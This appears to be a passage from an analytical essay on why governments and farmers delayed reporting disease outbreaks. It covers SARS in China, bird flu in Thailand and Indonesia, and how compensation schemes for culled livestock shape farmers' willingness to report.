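Some of the delay would have happened under any government. Doctors had no test for a virus that nobody had yet identified, and its early symptoms resembled those of other lung infections. Even the secret report of 27 January did not mention signs that the disease was highly contagious. Hong Kong and Canada had more money and a free press, but their hospitals also struggled to control the disease.

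China's public health system was also short of funds. The government's share of health spending had fallen from 34 percent in 1978 to less than 20 percent, and fewer than 3,000 of Beijing's 66,000 health workers were familiar with respiratory diseases. *Role of China in the Quest To Define and Control Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (Breiman, Evans and colleagues, 2003) reports that samples from many Guangdong patients were still in storage, awaiting laboratory tests. Nieman Reports' *Medical Reporting* says that the officials who first suppressed the news could hardly have known how badly their gamble would turn out.

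These explanations fit the early weeks much better than the later ones:

| Period | What happened | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November to mid-December | Nobody recognised a new disease | A handful of scattered pneumonia cases |
| Mid-December to 27 January | Experts investigated; officials denied an epidemic in Heyuan | Real uncertainty among the experts, concealment from the public |
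| 27 January to 11 February | Hospitals received a late warning and the public none | The secrecy rule, and to a lesser extent the holiday |
| 11 February to early March | Officials announced the outbreak, played it down and then stopped press coverage | Partly honest optimism, partly concern for stability |
| Early March to 20 April | Beijing hid most of its cases | Concealment, which the army's separate hospitals made easier |

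*Public Health Crises In Comparison* (2021) describes the first months as a local cover-up. This seems too harsh for November and most of December, when there was little to cover up. The province also did not hide the outbreak from the capital for long, since the ministry's team was in Guangzhou 18 days after the investigation in Heyuan.

The three days the report lay unopened probably mattered less than is commonly thought. Xu and colleagues counted 173 people who fell ill in January, about nine times as many as in December, so cases were doubling roughly every ten days. At that rate, a three-day delay means about 23 percent more cases. The true increase may well be higher, because the epidemic was growing faster by the end of January, but the weeks of silence in March did far more harm.

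Guangdong's epidemic peaked at about 55 new cases a day at the end of the first week of February, then declined. Xu and colleagues think the likely reason was the control measures that hospitals had just introduced, such as strict isolation, protective equipment and a ban on visitors. The city's claim on 11 February to have the illness under control was therefore premature, but it had some basis. Guangdong's hospitals had probably also learned how to contain SARS some weeks before it reached Beijing, yet Beijing's doctors treated their first patients without that knowledge. A shortage of money or equipment does not explain why they lacked it. The Taipei Times (2006) reported that WHO's history of the epidemic criticised China for withholding information and denying the outbreak in the critical early months.

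### A reporting system that bypasses local officials

The authorities' first remedy was to punish officials, and by the end of May they had disciplined nearly 1,000 for a slack response to SARS. In May the government also issued emergency regulations that required officials to report emergencies promptly and truthfully. It later revised them as the State Council's *Regulation on Responses to Public Health Emergencies* (2011).

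Some of the new pressure discouraged honest reporting. Local officials had to sign pledges that made them personally responsible for SARS cases in their area, regardless of the state of its clinics. The threat of punishment for hiding an outbreak deters concealment, but officials who can also be punished for having one have a reason not to report it. Even after the April warning, Huang saw signs of this problem in the official case numbers, which tended to fall once senior leaders had demanded a reduction.

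The more lasting remedy was an internet-based reporting system that China opened in 2004. Hospitals, including those in villages and townships, could use it to report cases directly to the national CDC and the health ministry. Reports no longer had to pass through county, city and provincial offices, each with its own reason to hold them back, so provincial officials could not keep a case from Beijing once a doctor had entered it.

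By 2014 the system covered 39 diseases, 97 percent of hospitals and 89 percent of township clinics. Hospitals had to report a public health emergency within two hours of discovering it. From 2008 a program searched the incoming data every day for unusual clusters and alerted CDC staff by text message. *Public Health Crises In Comparison* cites a study in which the program flagged all 30 dengue outbreaks between 2009 and 2012.

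Dengue is an easy test, however, because doctors know the disease and have a category for reporting it. With a new disease, a doctor in a hospital that needs good relations with the local health authorities first has to decide that an odd pneumonia is worth reporting. In December 2019, the first reports of a new pneumonia in Wuhan did not reach Beijing through the reporting system.

Under the reforms, the *Law of the People's Republic of China on the Prevention and Treatment of Infectious Diseases* (2004) requires the armed forces to follow the same rules as everyone else, but their own health department supervises them.

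### Limits on the press that stayed

The government wanted better information for itself but gave the public less than it seemed to promise. Provincial health authorities gained the right to publish figures on notifiable diseases without first asking the ministry, but journalists and ordinary citizens did not. On the day the government released its new emergency regulations, a Beijing newspaper warned that people who spread rumours about SARS could go to prison for up to five years. The police investigated 107 cases of such "rumours" spread by phone or internet.

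CECC's *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak* lists actions taken against the press just before the dismissals and in the months after them. The state news agency, Xinhua, fired two editors for publishing a document about SARS. The authorities replaced the editor of Southern Weekend, a newspaper known for covering sensitive subjects, with a former propaganda official. In June they blocked an issue of the magazine Caijing that discussed the government's handling of the epidemic. Newspapers could criticise local officials, but not the censorship or the central government's part in the delay.

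When SARS briefly returned in the winter, officials detained and questioned journalists from the newspaper that first reported the new cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges for China's Political, Social, and Economic Transformation*. The government did not immediately punish Jiang for his letter about SARS. In 2004 he wrote another letter, asking the government to reassess the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, and he later spent eight months under house arrest. Hong Kong Free Press reports that mainland media did not mention his death in 2023.

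A 2007 emergency law required citizens to report what they knew to their local government or a designated institution. It did not protect people who drew attention to the government's own failure to report.

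## Bird flu in Thailand and its neighbours, 2003 to 2004

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that kills most of the chickens it infects. People occasionally catch it from sick or dead birds, and about half of those known to have caught it by early 2006 died. SARS was new to doctors when it appeared in Guangdong, but Asian vets had known about H5N1 since 1997. That year it killed six people in Hong Kong, and the authorities ended the outbreak with a three-day slaughter of poultry. Laboratories could already test for H5N1 when it spread through East and Southeast Asia in the winter of 2003 to 2004.

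Thailand was then the world's fourth-largest exporter of chicken. It also had an elected government, outspoken senators and newspapers that printed farmers' complaints, so ministers could deny the outbreak but not stop others from contradicting them.

### Fowl cholera and bronchitis

Large numbers of chickens began dying in central Thailand in November 2003. The Bangkok Post's *Farmers aghast as poultry drop dead* (2004) describes a farmer in Nakhon Pathom province who had lost about 10,000. The birds ran a high temperature, bled internally and died suddenly. Agriculture officials blamed fowl cholera, a bacterial disease, and ordered farmers to dispose of infected birds. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Thai government takes heat for its handling of bird flu*, reports of people in hospital with severe breathing problems were dismissed as rumours spread by rival exporting countries.

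The Vietnamese farmers in the earlier interviews mostly kept quiet about dying flocks, but many Thai farmers complained loudly. On 12 January 2004 they accused the Livestock Department of hiding bird flu on hundreds of farms. Others contacted the Consumer Force Association, whose president, Viroj Na Bangchang, said the government was putting the economy ahead of consumers' safety. According to AsiaNews' *Chickens die in Thailand too*, Newin Chidchob, the deputy agriculture minister, answered that the authorities had killed 847,000 chickens since November to stop cholera and that the situation was under control.

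In mid-January Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra told reporters that "Thai chickens are safe" and that bird flu was not the cause of the deaths. Newin added that tests had found cholera and bronchitis, according to *Thai PM Insists No Bird Flu In Thailand* (2004), a report by the trade news service eFeedLink. The following week Thaksin had television crews film his cabinet eating chicken for lunch, much as John Gummer had offered his daughter a beefburger in 1990. A poultry industry group promised a million baht, about $25,600, to anyone in Thailand who died after eating chicken. The group was unlikely to have to pay, because people were catching the virus by handling birds, not from cooked meat.

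On 22 January Senator Nirun Phitakwatchara announced that a boy in Suphanburi province had tested positive, and accused officials of hiding the outbreak "for business and political reasons". Thaksin said the laboratory needed another day or two. The next day the government confirmed the virus at an egg farm in Suphanburi and in two boys.

Thaksin visited the province that Sunday, 25 January. "We have suspected this for about a couple of weeks," he said, adding that he had kept it from the public to avoid panic, according to the Irish Examiner's *Thai govt suspected bird flu weeks ago*. The day before, his spokesman had told the journalist Ehrlich that "there was no attempt at covering up" (*Thailand Denies Bird Flu Cover-up*). If Thaksin's estimate is right, he had suspected bird flu since about 11 January, and already did when he told reporters that the chickens had died of something else.

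### What the exports were worth

Thai poultry exports earned about $1.2 billion in 2003, and Japan and the European Union bought more than 80 percent of them. Ministers knew how importers would react to bird flu because Thailand had recently profited from their reactions to outbreaks in China, the Netherlands and Belgium. The resulting shortages had raised the price of Thai chicken in Japan and Europe. Thailand's own agriculture ministry had also banned poultry from infected countries.

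On a farm visit the day before the confirmation, Newin said openly that if the authorities found the disease, the chicken industry "will collapse immediately" and the country would lose more than 100 billion baht. That was nearly twice the value of a year's chicken exports. eFeedLink's *Thai Senator Accuse Officials Of Bird-Flu Cover Up* (2004) reports that Japan, worried by the confusion, banned Thai chicken that same day without waiting for a laboratory result. The European Union had followed by 25 January, two days after the confirmation. Thailand could then export only cooked chicken.

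Importers were willing to act on suspicion, so silence could only delay the bans. But exports brought in about $23 million a week, so two weeks of silence protected roughly $46 million in sales, and silence over the whole period from early November protected about $275 million.

Most of this money went to large companies. HISO's *Facing the Challenge of Bird Flu* (2006), a chapter in an annual review of Thai health, says about 20 companies accounted for most production for export. Small farms and backyard keepers made up 98 percent of the poultry workforce but raised only 10 percent of the chickens. Everyone who had caught bird flu by the time of the review was a small producer or a member of a small producer's family. A few more weeks of trade therefore mostly benefited large companies, while small producers and their families handled sick birds without a warning.

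### When officials knew

The government may have known for much longer than two weeks. On 30 January, officials from the National Institute of Animal Health, the government's reference laboratory, told a parliamentary committee that they had detected the disease as early as November. They said they had quietly begun control measures and withheld the findings to prevent panic, according to a USA Today report republished by KSL.

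The main scientific account, *Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1, Thailand, 2004* (Tiensin and colleagues, 2005), dates the first official confirmation to 23 January and does not mention a finding in November. Tiensin worked for the Livestock Department, which farmers had accused of the cover-up. His team does agree, based on when the first patients fell ill, that the virus had reached Thailand by the end of 2003.

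Slow testing explains only a little of the delay. Thai laboratories needed one or two days to grow the virus in eggs and about eight days to declare a sample negative, and they sent their first isolate to Hong Kong for identification. International experts quoted by eFeedLink (2004) said a test took less than a day. Even at their slower pace, the Thai laboratories could have confirmed or ruled out bird flu before Christmas if they had begun testing in earnest when the chickens started dying.

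The government's other explanation was bureaucratic failure. In eFeedLink's *Thailand Hope To Solve Bird Flu Problem Within Six Months* (2004), Thaksin acknowledged that "mistakes and human errors" were possible and said he had instructed his ministers to be open. Bureaucratic failure could explain the first two months. It is unclear from the press account of the committee hearing whether the institute told ministers what it had found, and officials may have kept the news from the government, as Beijing's city officials had done with SARS. But error cannot explain the silence in the second half of January, because Thaksin himself had given a reason for choosing to stay silent then.

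His reason had some basis. Critics had accused some governments of exaggerating the danger of SARS the year before, and a fall in chicken sales can ruin farmers whose birds are healthy. However, the government could have told people not to touch dead birds without telling them to stop eating chicken. Tiensin and colleagues also think the Thai public lost confidence in poultry because it lacked information.

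Some scientists working in Thailand at the time took a kinder view. Scott Dowell, who directed a joint programme of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Thai health ministry, told Schlatter for *Playing chicken with flu* (2004) that "with some exceptions, Thailand had been fairly transparent". Schlatter writes that any cover-up was short-lived. Dowell's description fits the health ministry, which he knew best. Thailand had begun a nationwide search for human cases in December, and the ministry announced the first two on the day the government confirmed the virus in poultry. The description fits the agriculture ministry much less well, because its officials had spent weeks telling farmers that their birds had cholera.

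### What the delay cost

Tiensin and colleagues counted 1,417 villages with infected poultry in 2004, spread across 60 of Thailand's 76 provinces. More than 62 million birds died of the virus or in culls, and 17 people caught it, of whom 12 died. Officials recorded 149 outbreaks in 32 provinces in the first week after the announcement, so the virus had already spread through much of the country. The researchers concluded that the virus went unidentified for too long after it arrived, and that this contributed to the scale of the epidemic.

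The size of its contribution is harder to judge, because the epidemic came in two waves and the second began more than five months after the government admitted to the first.

| | First wave, January to May 2004 | Second wave, from July 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Villages with infected poultry | 188 | 1,243 (to December) |
| Provinces | 42 | 51 |
| Birds dead or culled | About 60 million | About 3 million (to April 2005) |
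| Confirmed human cases | 12 (to March) | 5 (rest of 2004) |

Most of the infected villages were recorded after the silence ended, but nearly all of the birds were lost before the summer. Both measures are distorted. In the first wave, officials killed many flocks without testing them and so missed infected villages. They also culled within five kilometres of each outbreak, which killed millions of healthy birds. Earlier action would probably have meant fewer outbreaks and culls, so the delay may well account for a large part of the 60 million birds lost.

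Delayed reporting explains less of the second wave. Ducks can carry H5N1 without looking ill, and Thai farmers trucked flocks of them from one harvested rice field to the next. An earlier response might have kept the virus from becoming established in these flocks. But nobody could trace how the virus had first entered the country, and wild birds may have brought it back.

A warning could have mattered a great deal for the people who fell ill. *Human Disease from Influenza A (H5N1), Thailand, 2004* (2005) reports that all of the first 12 confirmed patients lived in villages with abnormal chicken deaths, and that eight had touched dead chickens.

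One of these patients was a six-year-old called Captain Boonmanuch. Chickens in his village had been dying since mid-December, and he fell ill on 5 January after carrying one to his uncle's house. His mother had read about bird flu in other countries and told the doctors that his symptoms sounded similar, but they replied that there was no evidence of it in Thailand. They diagnosed bird flu on 23 January and gave him antiviral drugs, which work best early in the illness, but he died less than three days later.

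If the government began to suspect bird flu only around 11 January, a prompt announcement would have come too late to prevent his infection, but it might have led his doctors to test and treat him over a week sooner. If officials knew in November, a warning might have stopped him from picking up the chicken.

### Indonesia and South Korea

Indonesia took longer to admit its outbreak. *Avian flu hits Indonesia; human cases increase*, from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that an official said the first signs appeared in Central Java on 29 August 2003. The government announced that the disease was bird flu 149 days later, on 25 January 2004. Until then it had blamed Newcastle disease, a poultry virus that is harmless to people.

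The explanation was partly true. *Indonesia Poultry and Products Avian Influenza (AI) Outbreak 2004* (Katial-Zemany, Rangkuti and Nababan, 2004) reports that government teams investigating in October found Newcastle disease along with a virus they could not identify. Later tests showed that the unidentified virus was avian influenza. The head of animal husbandry still attributed about 60 percent of the 4.7 million deaths to Newcastle disease, according to *Flu killed millions of birds, Indonesia admits* in The Irish Times.

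Industry sources said that officials and leading poultry companies had agreed in December to keep the outbreak quiet for a while (Asmarani, 2004, *Government under fire over cover-up*). The ministry denied giving in to business pressure and said it had wanted to establish whether the strain was H5N1. It held its press briefing a day after a veterinarians' association announced that about 10 million chickens had died. "We didn't plan to announce anything yet, but the media have raised this," a spokesman said, according to a news report archived by APSN (2004).

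The chairman of the Indonesian Farmers Association complained in Reuters' *CRITICISM OF INDONESIA'S HANDLING OF OUTBREAK OF BIRD FLU* that the wrong diagnosis had led farmers to vaccinate their chickens against Newcastle disease. Other farmers realised that it was bird flu and obtained the right vaccine from China. Many farmers sold infected birds.

Indonesia's government was probably more worried about problems at home than about export bans. Japan, its largest foreign market for poultry, bought only $4.8 million worth in 2002, while domestic production of poultry meat was worth about $1.5 billion a year. The government faced elections in 2004 and could not afford to pay farmers for culled flocks. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inaction Blamed in Indonesian Bird Flu Crisis*, an agriculture official said that Indonesia would not kill living birds on infected farms because "the farmers will ask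 for compensation". Thailand's ministers also had domestic reasons for silence, so the size of the country's export trade does not prove that exports were their only motive.

South Korea reported H5N1 in mid-December, more than five weeks before Thailand. The comparison is rough, because the virus may have been spreading in Thailand for longer. Still, the South Korean report gave Thai officials a strong reason to doubt that cholera was killing their chickens. Cambodia confirmed its outbreak on the same day as Thailand, according to eFeedLink's *Bird Flu Claims At Least Two Lives In Thailand* (2004), and Indonesia followed two days later. Governments may have found it easier to admit to bird flu, and harder to keep denying it, when their neighbours were admitting to it.

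### The second wave and the search of every village

Once importers had imposed bans, the export trade gave Thailand a reason to get rid of the disease quickly and to announce that it had. According to *All Eyes on Thailand's Efforts at Containing Bird Flu* (Macan-Markar, 2004), in February Thailand became the first of the badly affected countries to report that it had contained bird flu. The report was premature, as the first wave continued until 24 May and the authorities confirmed the virus again on 3 July, on egg farms north of Bangkok.

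Critics said the government had waited almost two weeks to announce the July outbreak. Senator Kraisak Choonhavan, quoted in eFeedLink's *Thailand Criticised Over Latest Bird Flu Outbreaks* (2004), said ministers were "too concerned about exports when the market will find out anyway". The government's spokesman denied that exports were the reason. He said the government avoided "a lot of publicity" so that the public would not panic, much the same reason Thaksin had given in January.

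The health ministry was more forthcoming. On 23 July it discussed two children with suspected bird flu while their tests were still under way, and called one a "probable" case, according to CIDRAP's *Avian flu suspected in two Thai children* (2004). In January, a senator had forced the disclosure of similar news.

From July, if more than 10 percent of the birds on a farm died within a day, Thai officials had to destroy the flock at once and test afterwards, so they could no longer delay a cull to wait for laboratory results. They also stopped culling all birds within five kilometres and limited culls to the village, a one-kilometre zone or suspected farms, partly because the public disliked mass culls. This change also meant that a farmer who reported sick birds put fewer of his neighbours' flocks at risk.

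In October, livestock workers and volunteer health workers searched villages across the country for sick and dead poultry and urged farmers to report them. Tiensin and colleagues thought that large farms had been reporting quickly, encouraged by compensation, while people who lost a few backyard chickens mostly had not. The number of new infected flocks peaked at 61 a day in mid-October, at least partly because so many people were looking. A national plan approved in January 2005 called for outbreaks to be reported within 12 hours. Human cases fell from 17 in 2004 to 5 in 2005.

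## Compensation and farmers' willingness to report, 1988 to 2026

Compensation repays owners and can also give them a reason to call a vet. In the early years of BSE, people in Britain argued over how large the payment had to be before farmers would call. In 2004, Indonesia did not cull birds on infected farms because it could not afford to pay for them, while large Thai farms, which could expect payment, mostly reported quickly.

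### Half price for a sick cow

When the British government began slaughtering suspected BSE cases in August 1988, it paid half the animal's market value if the disease was confirmed, up to a ceiling linked to the average market price, according to Hansard. If the animal proved healthy, the owner got its full value. The junior agriculture minister David Maclean said that half was fair for an animal that was "terminally ill and therefore worthless" (Hansard, 1990).

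Under this rule, the more certain a farmer was that a cow had BSE, the less he could expect to receive for reporting her. If the cow would be worth £600 healthy, a farmer who thought there was a 20 percent chance of BSE could expect 0.2 × £300 + 0.8 × £600 = £540. At 90 percent, he could expect £330. A cow in the early stages could still fetch most of her normal price at market, so the farmers with the best-founded suspicions had the strongest financial reason to sell.

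According to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry*, the Southwood working party wanted full compensation so that farmers would not send infected cattle into the food chain. Southwood told the inquiry that the ministry's most senior official, Sir Derek Andrews, had said he hoped the group's recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews disputed this.

In February 1990 Maclean told Parliament, according to Hansard, that a veterinary journal had found no evidence of farmers sending sick cattle for slaughter because of the compensation rate. William Hague, then a backbench MP, asked him to accept that "no farmer should be worse off because of reporting" a suspected case. Five days later the government announced that it would pay full market value, or the average market price if that was lower.

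About three weeks after the higher compensation rate took effect, the MP Roland Boyes told Parliament of "a staggering increase" in notified cases. According to Hansard, he took this as proof that contaminated cows had been entering the food chain. But cases were rising steeply anyway, as cattle infected years earlier fell ill. The BSE Inquiry later found no sign that the lower rate had caused large-scale under-reporting. Some farmers may still have sold cattle early undetected, since nobody tested animals that appeared healthy at slaughter.

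### The pig farm at Heddon-on-the-Wall

Bobby Waugh fattened pigs on waste food from schools and restaurants at Burnside Farm, in Heddon-on-the-Wall, Northumberland. Defra's *Origin of the UK Foot and Mouth Disease epidemic in 2001* (2002) concludes that the epidemic began there, probably because the pigs ate waste containing infected meat. On 24 February 2001 experts found pigs with lesions they judged to be 12 days old, so the disease was on the farm by 12 February. It could have arrived as early as 26 January.

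Waugh did not report the disease in his pigs. The authorities first heard of a suspected case on 19 February, from an abattoir in Essex that had received his pigs, and traced it to his farm four days later. By then the wind had carried the virus to a neighbouring farm, which sold 16 sheep, some of them infected, at Hexham market on 13 February. Dealers took sheep from Hexham to Longtown market in Cumbria, which handled at least 24,500 sheep in the following days. At least 57 farms had the virus by 20 February, and the epidemic eventually reached 2,026 cases.

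A report on 12 February would have given officials one day to stop the sale at Hexham. An earlier report could have prevented much more, but Defra could not establish when the first pigs fell ill because Waugh had already sent some of them to slaughter. In 1967, vets detected foot-and-mouth within four days of the first signs on the first affected farm.

Waugh said he had not known the disease was there. *Guilty verdict* (Farmers Weekly, 2002) reports that a district judge did not accept this and convicted him in May 2002 on nine charges, including failure to notify and feeding unprocessed waste. *Pig farmer is tagged for failure to report foot-and-mouth* (Herbert, 2002) reports that his sentence was a three-month overnight curfew, a 15-year ban on keeping farm animals and £10,000 towards the prosecution's costs. The judge told him he was "not to be a scapegoat" for what followed.

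The authorities had missed chances too. Two of the pigs were lame at an inspection in December 2000, and a council officer wanted firmer action than the "quiet word in the ear" the ministry preferred, according to The Independent's *Farmer found guilty of failing to report foot-and-mouth*. The trial also revealed that the ministry's vets in the north were unfamiliar with the signs of foot-and-mouth. Defra acknowledged that farmers had received little information about the signs since the last outbreak.

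Better compensation for the pigs might not have changed Waugh's behaviour. A vet who came to examine sick pigs could also have noticed the unprocessed waste, and compensation for livestock does not make up for a prosecution or a lost licence.

### Burying the dead and selling the living

*Culling and Indemnities in Management of Infectious Animal Disease* (Hennessy, 2016) quotes a farming phrase for concealing disease, "shoot, shovel and shut up". Concealment makes most financial sense once the animals are dead, because a carcass has no sale value and many schemes pay nothing for it. A report then brings the farmer only an inspection and restrictions.

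After outbreaks of swine fever and foot-and-mouth, Belgium and the Netherlands stopped paying for dead animals and paid only part of the value of sick ones, so that each day of delay would cost the farmer money. Suppose a farmer has 100 pigs worth £100 each. If he reports the disease after the first death, he can be paid for up to 99 pigs. After 80 deaths, he can get at most £2,000, which may not cover the income he loses while his sheds are empty. The rule therefore rewards early reporting but gives farmers who delay little reason to report later.

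Traders work to a shorter horizon than farmers, because they hold an animal for a few days and profit from the difference between two prices. A trader who has paid £100 for a pig that looks slightly unwell may get £90 for it now and nothing a few days later. Selling passes any further loss to the buyer, and the trader has no herd of his own for the disease to spread through. Even if a compensation scheme covers traders, money that arrives months later is a poor substitute for an immediate cash sale.

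### Hidden care and hidden infection

Farmers know how well they have protected their animals, and they are the first to know when the animals are sick. *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection* (Gramig, Horan and Wolf, 2008) models a government that can observe neither. The moral hazard arises when a farmer decides how much to spend on biosecurity, meaning precautions such as clean boots and secure fences. Adverse selection, the problem that arises when one side knows more about its own condition than the other, comes later, when the farmer may hide an infection.

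While the herd is healthy, the farmer earns π and spends wb on biosecurity, where b is the amount of care and w is its unit cost. Care makes infection less likely and tends to reduce θ, the share of the herd that becomes infected.

Once the herd is infected, the farmer decides whether to report. In the model he must remove the infected animals either way, so he always loses their value, λ, and a further amount, χ, from the interruption to his business. If he reports, the government pays him compensation τ. If he stays silent, the government finds out with probability q and pays him τ minus a fine f. If it doesn't find out, he sells the animals quietly for σ.

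| Farmer's choice | Income after infection |
|---|---|
| Reports | π − λ − χ + τ |
| Stays silent and is found out | π − λ − χ + τ − f |
| Stays silent and is not found out | π − λ − χ + σ |

A farmer who considers only average income in the current period does at least as well by reporting when τ + f × q/(1 − q) ≥ σ. The full model also assumes that farmers dislike risk and that a private cull may fail to clear the disease.

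A higher payment encourages farmers to report infections but weakens their motive to prevent them. If the government's payment τ covers every loss (τ = λ + χ), a farmer who takes no precautions earns π even after an infection. That is more than the π − wb he would earn by spending wb on precautions and avoiding infection.

*The impact of federal indemnification on livestock biosecurity* (Muhammad and Jones, 2008) shows how quickly farmers' incentive to spend on prevention weakens as compensation rises. If compensation covers a share δ of the damage, a farmer will spend another pound on prevention only if it prevents at least 1/(1 − δ) pounds of damage. That is £2 at 50 percent compensation and £5 at 80 percent.

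Gramig and colleagues therefore use separate tools to encourage reporting and care. The government sets the fine high enough that even the farmer with the least reason to report will do so. It can then design the payment to encourage care by leaving the farmer with part of the loss. A high infected share (θ) suggests that the farmer took few precautions, so the payment falls as θ rises over at least part of its range. US compensation at the time instead rose with infection, because it paid the disease-free value of each culled animal.

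The infected share is an unreliable signal for a disease as contagious as foot-and-mouth, which can spread widely even on a well-run farm. The researchers suggest basing payment on that share only for less contagious diseases, and adding a bonus for low infection when the disease is more contagious.

### A herd worth £100,000

Fraser (2016), in *Compensation Payments and Animal Disease*, disputes the conclusion that a single payment cannot encourage both biosecurity and reporting. His illustrative numbers can be applied to a herd worth £100,000. The herd has a 45 percent chance of infection without biosecurity, and a 25 percent chance if the farmer spends £10,000 on it. If the herd is infected, the farmer can sell it for £50,000 without reporting the disease, with a 10 percent chance that the authorities find out and impose a fine equal to the compensation.

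If the farmer takes precautions and would report, and compensation is £48,000, his expected income is 0.75 × £100,000 + 0.25 × £48,000 − £10,000 = £77,000. The table compares this with his other options at three rates of payment.

| | Paid £40,000 | Paid £48,000 | Paid £60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes care, reports | £75,000 | **£77,000** | £80,000 |
| Takes care, hides | **£76,500** | £76,300 | £76,000 |
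| No care, reports | £73,000 | £76,600 | **£82,000** |
| No care, hides | £75,700 | £75,340 | £74,800 |

It is worthwhile for the farmer both to protect his herd and to report an infection only if compensation is between about £45,500 and £50,000. At £40,000 he protects the herd but hides an infection, and at £60,000 he reports it but doesn't pay for protection. Fraser's own range, which allows for risk aversion, is £45,200 to £50,500 for the more cautious of his two farmers.

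So a single payment can get a farmer both to take precautions and to report, but the government would have to set it within a narrow range that differs from farm to farm. If precautions cost £12,000 instead of £10,000, no rate of compensation makes them worthwhile. The farmer then goes without them, hiding an infection if the payment is below about £45,500 and reporting it if the payment is higher. The range can also disappear where disease is common, and Fraser proposes subsidising biosecurity in those areas.

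In theory, a separate fine for hiding disease can solve this problem. Even if precautions cost £12,000, a farmer who is sure to report will take them if compensation is below £40,000. The government could therefore pay £39,000 and set the fine high enough to outweigh the gain from selling quietly. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed £110,000, which is more than the herd is worth. With a 25 percent chance, £44,000 would be enough. Hennessy doubts that such punishment works well in practice, because a farmer often only suspects a disease, and because several farms may be infected at nearly the same time.

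The government can instead make payment conditional on biosecurity. Suppose it pays £60,000 to farmers who pass an inspection and £20,000 to those who fail, and fines anyone caught hiding an infection £60,000. Even if precautions cost £12,000, a farmer who takes them and reports any infection can expect £78,000, while a farmer who skips them can expect at most £74,800, by hiding any infection.

The drawback is that farmers who neglected their precautions now have more reason to hide an infection. Such a farmer would get £20,000 for reporting it, but could expect £44,000 from selling in secret, after allowing for the fine. Hennessy also points out that once an outbreak begins, a government may find it politically impossible to refuse payment, and farmers can foresee this.

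### Losses the payment leaves out

Governments usually compensate farmers for destroyed animals and often pay for disposal. According to Hennessy, farmers typically have to pay for cleaning themselves and are not compensated for the time their business is closed or for losing skilled workers and customers. Buyers who have found another supplier may not come back. Taiwan was the world's third-largest pork exporter before foot-and-mouth disease closed its export markets in 1997, and it never regained its share.

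Horan and Wolf, in *The Economics of Managing Infectious Wildlife Disease When Livestock are at Risk*, estimated the loss from interrupted production as revenue minus the costs that stop when the animals are gone. This came to $1,160 a year per dairy cow and $127 per beef steer. A farmer with 100 dairy cows would therefore lose $116,000 in a year without them, even if the government paid the full value of every cow.

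Farmers in Michigan behaved much as one would expect from these numbers. When bovine tuberculosis infected cattle there, the state let owners choose between culling the whole herd and testing it repeatedly, removing only infected animals. All 29 infected beef herds were fully culled, while the owners of the infected dairy herds chose testing, though the comparison is lopsided because there were only two dairy herds.

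Losses that compensation doesn't cover, such as lost customers, give farmers a reason to keep disease out. Muhammad and Jones find that if an outbreak also lowers the price of a farm's animals enough, the farmer may take more care than he would with neither a compensation scheme nor this price effect. According to a review that Hennessy summarises, the worry about overgenerous payment is overblown for the same reason.

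However, the same losses can discourage reporting. The model of Gramig and colleagues leaves this out by assuming that farmers face the same interruption whether or not they report. That may be roughly true if the disease kills most of the herd. It is much less true if a farmer can sell three sick cows and keep milking the rest, while a report would lead to a cull of all 100. Horan and Wolf allow the losses from reporting and not reporting to differ, and find that paying farmers only for the animals may then be too little to get them to report.

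Neighbours lose money as well. Authorities usually restrict movement around an infected farm, so owners of healthy pigs nearby have to keep feeding animals they had planned to sell. Schemes that pay only for culled animals give these neighbours nothing. Reporting an outbreak can therefore cause losses for people the farmer has to live among.

One remedy is to compensate farmers for downtime as well, but only if they reported promptly and had taken reasonable precautions. Paying for future losses without conditions could be very expensive. Hennessy cites work by Sheriff and Osgood suggesting that if a report damages a farm's reputation for years, the payment needed to persuade farmers to report may be so high that owners of healthy herds report too.

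### Evidence from scrapie payments and surveys

The longest record of payments comes from US programmes against scrapie, a sheep disease that British scientists compared with BSE. Kuchler and Hamm studied the years 1952 to 1995, during which the government repeatedly changed the payment rate. According to Hennessy's summary, farmers found and handed in more animals when the payment rose relative to the market price, and the number of animals rose by a larger percentage than the ratio of payment to price. Farmers also handed in a burst of animals when the government told them in 1993 that it would replace the programme.

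This is good evidence that farmers respond to money, but weaker evidence that payment controls disease. Muhammad and Jones point out that a higher payment can increase reports either because owners report more of their sick animals or because they take less care and have more sick animals to report. The burst in 1993 fits the first explanation better. Some farmers probably already knew where to find infected sheep, since they could hardly have produced that many at short notice.

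Surveys show that money is only part of a farmer's decision whether to report. Elbers and colleagues interviewed Dutch pig farmers, and Hennessy lists their reasons for not reporting, which included not knowing the signs, shame, unclear procedures and distrust of government. Higher compensation would do little about these, though a farmer who distrusts the government may also doubt that it will pay.

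Baye, Zia and colleagues, in *Biosecurity indemnification and attitudes of United States swine producers*, surveyed pig producers across the United States from March to July 2022. Producers who trusted government agencies, saw a high risk of disease and intended to call a vet were more willing to invest in biosecurity and to report promptly. Those who earned a larger share of their income from the farm were also more willing to report promptly. Producers who had spent longer in the industry were less likely to report, which the researchers attributed to complacency.

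Baye and colleagues conclude that producers would take more precautions if compensation depended on them. Their survey supports this only indirectly, because it measured attitudes and intentions. African swine fever had not reached the United States, so no American pig farmer had to choose between quarantine and selling pigs without reporting the disease.

### Bird flu on American farms

H5N1 bird flu has been killing American poultry since early 2022. The US Department of Agriculture pays for the birds it orders destroyed but not for birds the virus has already killed, a limit much like the Belgian and Dutch rule. It also doesn't pay for the months when a barn stands empty. When a farmer raises birds that a company owns, the department splits the payment between them, so that the farmer, who is first to see a sick bird, also has something to gain from reporting it.

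By the end of 2024, the department had paid out more than $1 billion, and the virus had struck 67 commercial farms at least twice. These repeat infections suggest moral hazard but do not prove it, because a farm beside a lake with many wild ducks may be infected again despite good precautions. Large farms already needed a biosecurity plan to qualify for payment, but auditors checked it mostly on paper. In December 2024 the department tightened the rule so that a large farm that had been through an outbreak had to pass an inspection before restocking or lose its claim to compensation for a later outbreak.

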